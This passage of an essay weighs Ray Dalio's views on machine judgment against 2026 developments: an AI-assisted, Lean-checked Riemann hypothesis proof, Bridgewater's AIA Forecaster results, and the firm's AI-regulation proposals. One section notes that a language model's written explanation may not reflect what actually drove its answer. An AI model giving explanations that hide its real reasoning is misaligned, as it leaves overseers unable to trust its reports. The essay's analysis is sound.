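Dalio's prediction about imagination and synthesis has fared badly in mathematics. On November 20, 2026, nine years after Dalio's book, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with Anthropic's AI, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, calls it the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics.

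In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge says he was combining two quite different ideas in a simplified setting and guided the work to the right version of the real problem, after which Claude "far outpaced me". The result required a lot of synthesis. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's remark that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years.

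Dalio's 2019 claim that originality would not come from machine learning is wrong, at least for mathematics. Alpöge credits Claude with dozens of steps that left him in awe, including a suggestion for how long a central chain of constructions should be, so Claude did some of the inventing as well as the processing. Torres also notes that OpenAI had released hundreds of mathematical results the month before, most of them from a single prompt.

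Many experts were wrong too. Williams notes that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Williams also cautions that the ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, and that the same models might struggle to plan a wedding. Dalio had said only that computers would be slow to match "many" human abilities, and a proof about prime numbers has little bearing on common sense or on what people value.

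### Can checking replace understanding?

Mathematicians accepted the proof before they understood it. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check that each step follows logically from earlier ones. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) is a 265-page draft guide for human readers, but it still depends on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) nevertheless certified the proof as correct one day after the proof's release, once several independent programs had checked it.

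Dalio's rule allows people to rely on this proof, because the laws of logic won't change. But he trusted robot surgeons because they would repeat what surgeons had done many times, and nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis before. People can trust the proof because a computer checked each step. Dalio's rule leaves out this reason for trust, which requires neither repetition nor an understanding of how the proof works.

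People still have to understand what the computer has proved. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. His version looks right but is false, because zero is a natural number in Lean and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Buzzard also found that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. For the Riemann hypothesis, experts had already vetted the formal statement.

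They also need a reason to trust the checker. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that people found a series of bugs in Lean's checkers in 2026, after AI models had become good at finding them. He built a new checker with a proof that it cannot accept a false result, and the Lean community used it to check Alpöge's proof.

Even a perfect check shows only that a result is true, and people need to understand the ideas behind it to use them elsewhere. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston's view that mathematics produces "clarity and understanding", not just theorems. Such understanding resembles the educational value that Dalio said he would miss if he relied on algorithms he didn't understand.

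Investors have no comparable check for a trading rule. A proof checker could confirm that a program carries out its written rule. It would have caught the reversed hours in Dalio's thermostat formula if someone had correctly stated what the owner wanted. But it could not confirm that a trading rule will make money next year, because that depends on what other people decide to buy and sell.

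## What Dalio and Bridgewater have said and built in the age of language models

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous amounts of text instead of following rules that people wrote. In Dalio's terms, this is mimicking or data mining, because nobody supplies the logic. But a language model can give reasons for its answer and respond to objections, which the systems he warned about in 2017 could not do. Dalio now wants investors to argue with such a model. Bridgewater, under his successors, wants to build an AI that invests better than people do.

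### Dalio's AI partner

In his 2026 essay *Principled Thinking and AI Need to Go Together*, Dalio keeps his old method of writing down criteria, back-testing them and running them on a computer alongside his own judgment. He still rejects data mining, and he also warns against simply asking an AI what to do. He writes that even the most advanced AIs don't have enough insight for anyone to follow them blindly.

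The computer used to apply the rules, and Dalio looked for the cause when its answer differed from his. Now he wants an AI that explains its logic, debates it with him and helps improve the criteria. For example, an AI partner might object to the invented rule of holding fewer shares when short-term interest rates rise above long-term ones, because a central bank can push long-term rates down by buying bonds, without making borrowing any harder. The investor could then add a condition and test the rule again.

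Dalio says he now works this way at his family office, but in the essay he describes no decision that an AI partner changed and gives no results.

His main argument for keeping a person involved is that beating the market is a zero-sum game. If one investor earns more than the average, others must earn less, so widely known information is worth little.

This shows that an investor needs something competitors lack, but not that it has to be human insight. Private data or a better model might work just as well, and Bridgewater is betting on both.

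In February 2026, Dalio launched a chatbot version of himself that answers questions about markets and the economy using his logic. Anna Krasnova of the financial news site Oninvest was one of its first testers and later attended a private online meeting with Dalio himself. When Bridgewater was building PriOS, an employee remarked that it was like turning Dalio's brain into a computer, and Dalio objected. The chatbot comes closer to that description, although it answers questions rather than managing employees.

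At the meeting, Dalio complained that people want AI to tell them what to do, and advised them to use it to question their beliefs. A user could do either with his digital double, by asking it whether to buy gold or asking it to find the weaknesses in a plan to buy gold.

Dalio also thought it quite possible that machines would become vastly more intelligent while people lacked worldly wisdom, and that people using AI might then destroy each other. Oninvest published his remarks in a machine translation checked by an editor, so his exact words may have differed. In 2017 he had feared that AI could lead to "our demise" but had not explained how. He now gives a partial explanation, that people would use AI against one another.

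### Bridgewater's plan for an artificial investor

Greg Jensen, one of Bridgewater's chief investment officers, leads AIA Labs, the firm's AI research and investment group. On its web page *AIA Labs*, Bridgewater describes a move from expert systems to "a fully artificial investor that can outcompete humans".

The lab starts from Dalio's premises. Bridgewater says that traditional statistical systems lack "a deep understanding of cause and effect", that markets keep changing, and that nobody can navigate them reliably by pattern recognition alone. It wants its systems to explain their reasoning so that people can find errors and improve the systems. Dalio concludes from these premises that human understanding is still invaluable, but Bridgewater hopes to build an AI that has that understanding itself.

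For now, the firm is also pursuing something like the partnership between people and computers that Dalio describes. The lab gives its tools to the people who run Pure Alpha, and their feedback improves the AI. One tool, the Pocket Analyst, completes hours of exploratory research in minutes. Bridgewater expects the boundary between human and artificial intelligence in its research to disappear over time.

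In June 2026, researchers at Bridgewater's lab reported that even the simplest parts of an investor's job were surprisingly difficult for language models. They then trained a model that beat the leading general-purpose ones at filtering information, at a fraction of the cost. Bridgewater has an advantage in this kind of training because it owns decades of written reasoning about markets and centuries of economic data.

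Bridgewater says its AI systems manage "billions of dollars" and generate alpha, or returns beyond those from simply holding the market. It gives no figure, period or benchmark for those returns. In the risk statement on the same page, the firm warns that the output of AI tools will inevitably contain errors, "potentially materially so".

### How the AIA Forecaster works

The lab has published much more about its forecasting system. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that estimates the probability of yes-or-no events, such as a company releasing a product by the end of the year.

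The program has several AI agents research the same question separately. Each agent chooses its own searches, reads the results, decides what to look up next and then gives a probability. The answers can differ a lot because one agent may miss a key article or start from the wrong base rate (how often similar events have happened before).

A supervisor agent then reads the others' reasoning and looks for disagreements. When the researchers had a model combine the forecasts into a final number, it did worse than a simple average because it gave too much weight to outliers. They got better results by having the supervisor search for facts that could resolve the disagreements.

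People using Bridgewater's Dot Collector also tried to resolve a disagreement before the weighted vote decided it. However, they could see one another's votes, while the AI agents do their research independently.

The last step corrects for hedging. Language models tend to give answers too close to 50 percent, and might answer 60 percent when 85 percent would be right. The researchers suspect this comes from training in which people rate the models' answers. They correct it with a method called Platt scaling, a simple version of which turns a probability p into:

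p′ = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

For example, if a is 2, 60 percent becomes 69 percent, 80 percent becomes 94 percent, and 50 percent stays the same. The right value of a depends on how much the models' forecasts err toward 50 percent. If a new model's forecasts erred less in that direction, the old correction would make them overconfident.

### How well it forecasts

Alur and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where 1 means the event happened and 0 means it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 percent gets 0.25. They used an existing set of questions called ForecastBench and a harder set that they took from busy prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens:

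| Forecaster | ForecastBench (498 questions) | Prediction markets (1,610 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| AIA Forecaster | 0.108 | 0.126 |
| Superforecasters | 0.111 | Not tested |
| OpenAI's o3 model | 0.122 | 0.132 |
| Survey of the public | 0.145 | Not tested |
| Market price | Not tested | 0.111 |

The AIA Forecaster's score was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. This is impressive because the comparison used the median answer of about eight superforecasters per question, which is usually more accurate than one person's answer.

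The comparison with market prices matters more to an investor, because a forecast makes money only if it improves on the price. On the harder questions, the AIA Forecaster did worse than the market price, though it closed about 30 percent of the gap between o3 and the market. The 1,610 questions cover only 322 events, each at five different dates, so they amount to far fewer than 1,610 independent tests.

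The researchers also had to keep the system's searches from revealing what had already happened. A search for "Google stock price analysis", even one limited to old articles, can return a page that someone later updated with the outcome. The researchers estimate that about 1.65 percent of search results contained some leaked information.

The researchers used a language model to detect leaks and checked 502 of its decisions by hand. The model was right about 412 of the 421 results it called clean, but it caught only 16 of the 25 actual leaks. Testing the system on live markets was a better safeguard, because nobody knew their outcomes yet. In that test, the system was highly competitive with market prices, though the researchers call the sample modest.

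Leaks are an even bigger problem for Dalio's favorite test, running a rule on a century of data. A language model was trained on accounts of the Depression and the 2008 crisis, so asking it to predict them proves little. OpenAI says o3's knowledge cutoff is May 31, 2024, so only later events can test it fairly. An investor can instead have a model help write a rule and then run that rule on data from the 1930s, but the model's training data included how the 1930s turned out. People who write rules have the same problem to a lesser degree, since none of them has read as much history.

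### Do people still add anything?

Dalio compares his system to a chess program that chooses its moves while you choose yours, so that you can compare them and learn from each other. A reader commenting on his essay points out that this partnership didn't last in chess. The reader says that for about a decade after Deep Blue, a decent player with a program could beat the strongest programs playing alone, but that programs then improved so much that human changes almost always made the moves worse. The reader gives no source, but few chess players today would expect to improve on a top program's move.

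The same reader thinks markets are different because a pattern stops making money once everyone's computer has learned it, so people have to recognize when past patterns no longer hold. Alur and colleagues agree that widely available AI forecasters could make markets harder to predict. A program trained on the past will therefore sometimes fail, but a person may not notice the change any sooner. By Dalio's account, nearly everyone misjudged 2008, and an AI that searches the news can also find signs that conditions have changed.

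Bridgewater's own tests provide better evidence for partnership. On the harder questions, combining the AIA Forecaster with the market price worked better than using either alone, even though the AI was less accurate than the market. This can happen when their errors differ. Suppose the market gave two events chances of 60 and 90 percent, the AI gave them 90 and 50 percent, and both events happened. The market's Brier score is 0.085 and the AI's is 0.130, but the average of their forecasts does better, at 0.076.

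Prediction-market prices pool the judgments of many traders, so the result shows that AI can add to what a crowd knows. Dalio's claim is about a single investor working with an AI, which the study didn't test.

Still, a person who forecasts worse than the AI could be a useful partner if the two make different mistakes. An investment firm could test this by recording every time a person overrides the system and comparing the result with what the system would have earned on its own. If the overrides earn less, people no longer improve on the machine's decisions in investing, just as they no longer do in chess.

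### Can the AI's explanations be trusted?

Dalio and Bridgewater both want the AI to explain its decisions. This was easy with an expert system, because its explanation was the rule that produced the trade. A language model generates its explanation as more text, which may leave out what determined the answer.

Bridgewater argues that written reasoning helps AI systems learn and lets people find their mistakes. Alur and colleagues, for example, learned from a model's written reasoning that it gave too much weight to outliers. But a sensible-looking explanation may not show how a model reached its decision. When models gave only a 95 percent probability to an outcome that was certain, they wrote that unexpected things might happen, but the researchers suspect that the models' training made them hedge.

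The Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier goes further in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (2026), arguing that AI agents may represent the world so differently that nobody can translate their decision rules into human concepts. The agents could learn how people think while people still couldn't predict what the agents would do, which he calls "asymmetric understanding". He thinks this could make prices harder to interpret, and recommends keeping some markets separate so that people can fall back on them. His argument is theoretical, and he doesn't show that today's trading systems have reached this point.

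Dalio's method avoids part of the problem if the investor uses the AI only to develop criteria. Suppose the model suggests selling shares when borrowing costs rise, but its explanation of how it got the idea is false. The investor can still judge whether the rule makes sense, test it and have an ordinary program carry it out, so the trade follows from a rule that people can read. There is no such guarantee when an artificial investor makes each decision itself, even if its explanations sound good.

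### Bridgewater's calls for AI regulation

While building its artificial investor, Bridgewater has called for the government to regulate AI. This is the position of Jensen, chief executive Nir Bar Dea and their colleagues, not of Dalio.

On July 27, 2026, Bridgewater's three chief investment officers told clients that regulation had a crucial role in reducing harmful outcomes. According to Reuters, they also warned that it could disrupt spending on AI by lowering returns or making them less certain. The next day, in *A Critical Time for AI*, Jensen said that the growing ability of AI models created safety risks that strengthened the case for regulation.

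The firm published its main policy paper on August 4. The paper's summary in Bridgewater's *Research & Insights* calls for immediate action against "widespread societal disruption and catastrophic safety accidents". In a conversation Bridgewater published on August 27, Jensen and Bar Dea also discussed how to prepare for AI displacing workers.

Jensen was blunter on a podcast on September 11. According to the Chinese financial site Eastmoney (2026), he compared the situation to February 2020, just before Covid spread around the world, and said that, judging by history, people would do nothing until AI started killing people.

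Hedgeweek's *Bridgewater calls for AI tax and public ownership to spread benefits* (2026) describes the firm's proposals, which it has discussed informally with politicians of both parties:

- **A token tax.** The government would put a 35 percent tax on AI use. Tokens are the small pieces of text by which AI companies measure use.
- **Shares for citizens.** The government would use the money to buy shares in leading AI companies and give them to the public. Jensen prefers this to cash payments because politicians would have less control over the benefits.
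- **Oversight of the largest companies.** Any company with more than about 5 percent of American or global AI computing capacity could face extra supervision, as the most important banks do.
- **Interviews at AI laboratories.** Officials would regularly ask employees about the risks of new models and what their companies were doing about them.

Bridgewater estimates that the tax could raise up to $600 billion by 2030. Raising that much at a 35 percent rate would require about $1.7 trillion in taxable AI use. The $600 billion would buy about $1,760 in shares for each of 340 million Americans. The firm also suggests using the revenue to cut taxes on workers and support people who lose their jobs, which would leave less for shares.

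Another reason for the tax is that employers pay payroll taxes on people but not on AI, which gives them an incentive to automate even when a person would do the job equally well. HedgeCo's *Bridgewater Pitched Policymakers on an AI "Token Tax"* (2026) reports that critics doubt that the government could measure AI use well enough to tax it. They also ask whether buying AI shares would amount to more public support for the industry.

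Bridgewater acknowledges that its proposals would apply to its own use of AI. Observers noted that it could also benefit, because its AI investments might do better if the public were more accepting of AI. This potential benefit is a reason to examine the proposals carefully, but it doesn't make the firm's arguments about safety or taxes wrong.

Dalio, too, wants the gains from AI to be shared. In 2025 he called for a "redistribution policy" because he expected the top 1 to 10 percent to benefit most (Lichtenberg, 2025). In *Bulls and doomers are both right on AI, says Ray Dalio*, Pringle (2026) quotes his view that AI is both a huge boost to productivity and a bubble that will devastate many people. These views draw on his study of economic history, as do his warnings about China and declining American power. His advice to argue with AI rather than obey it comes from his decades of working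 with decision systems.
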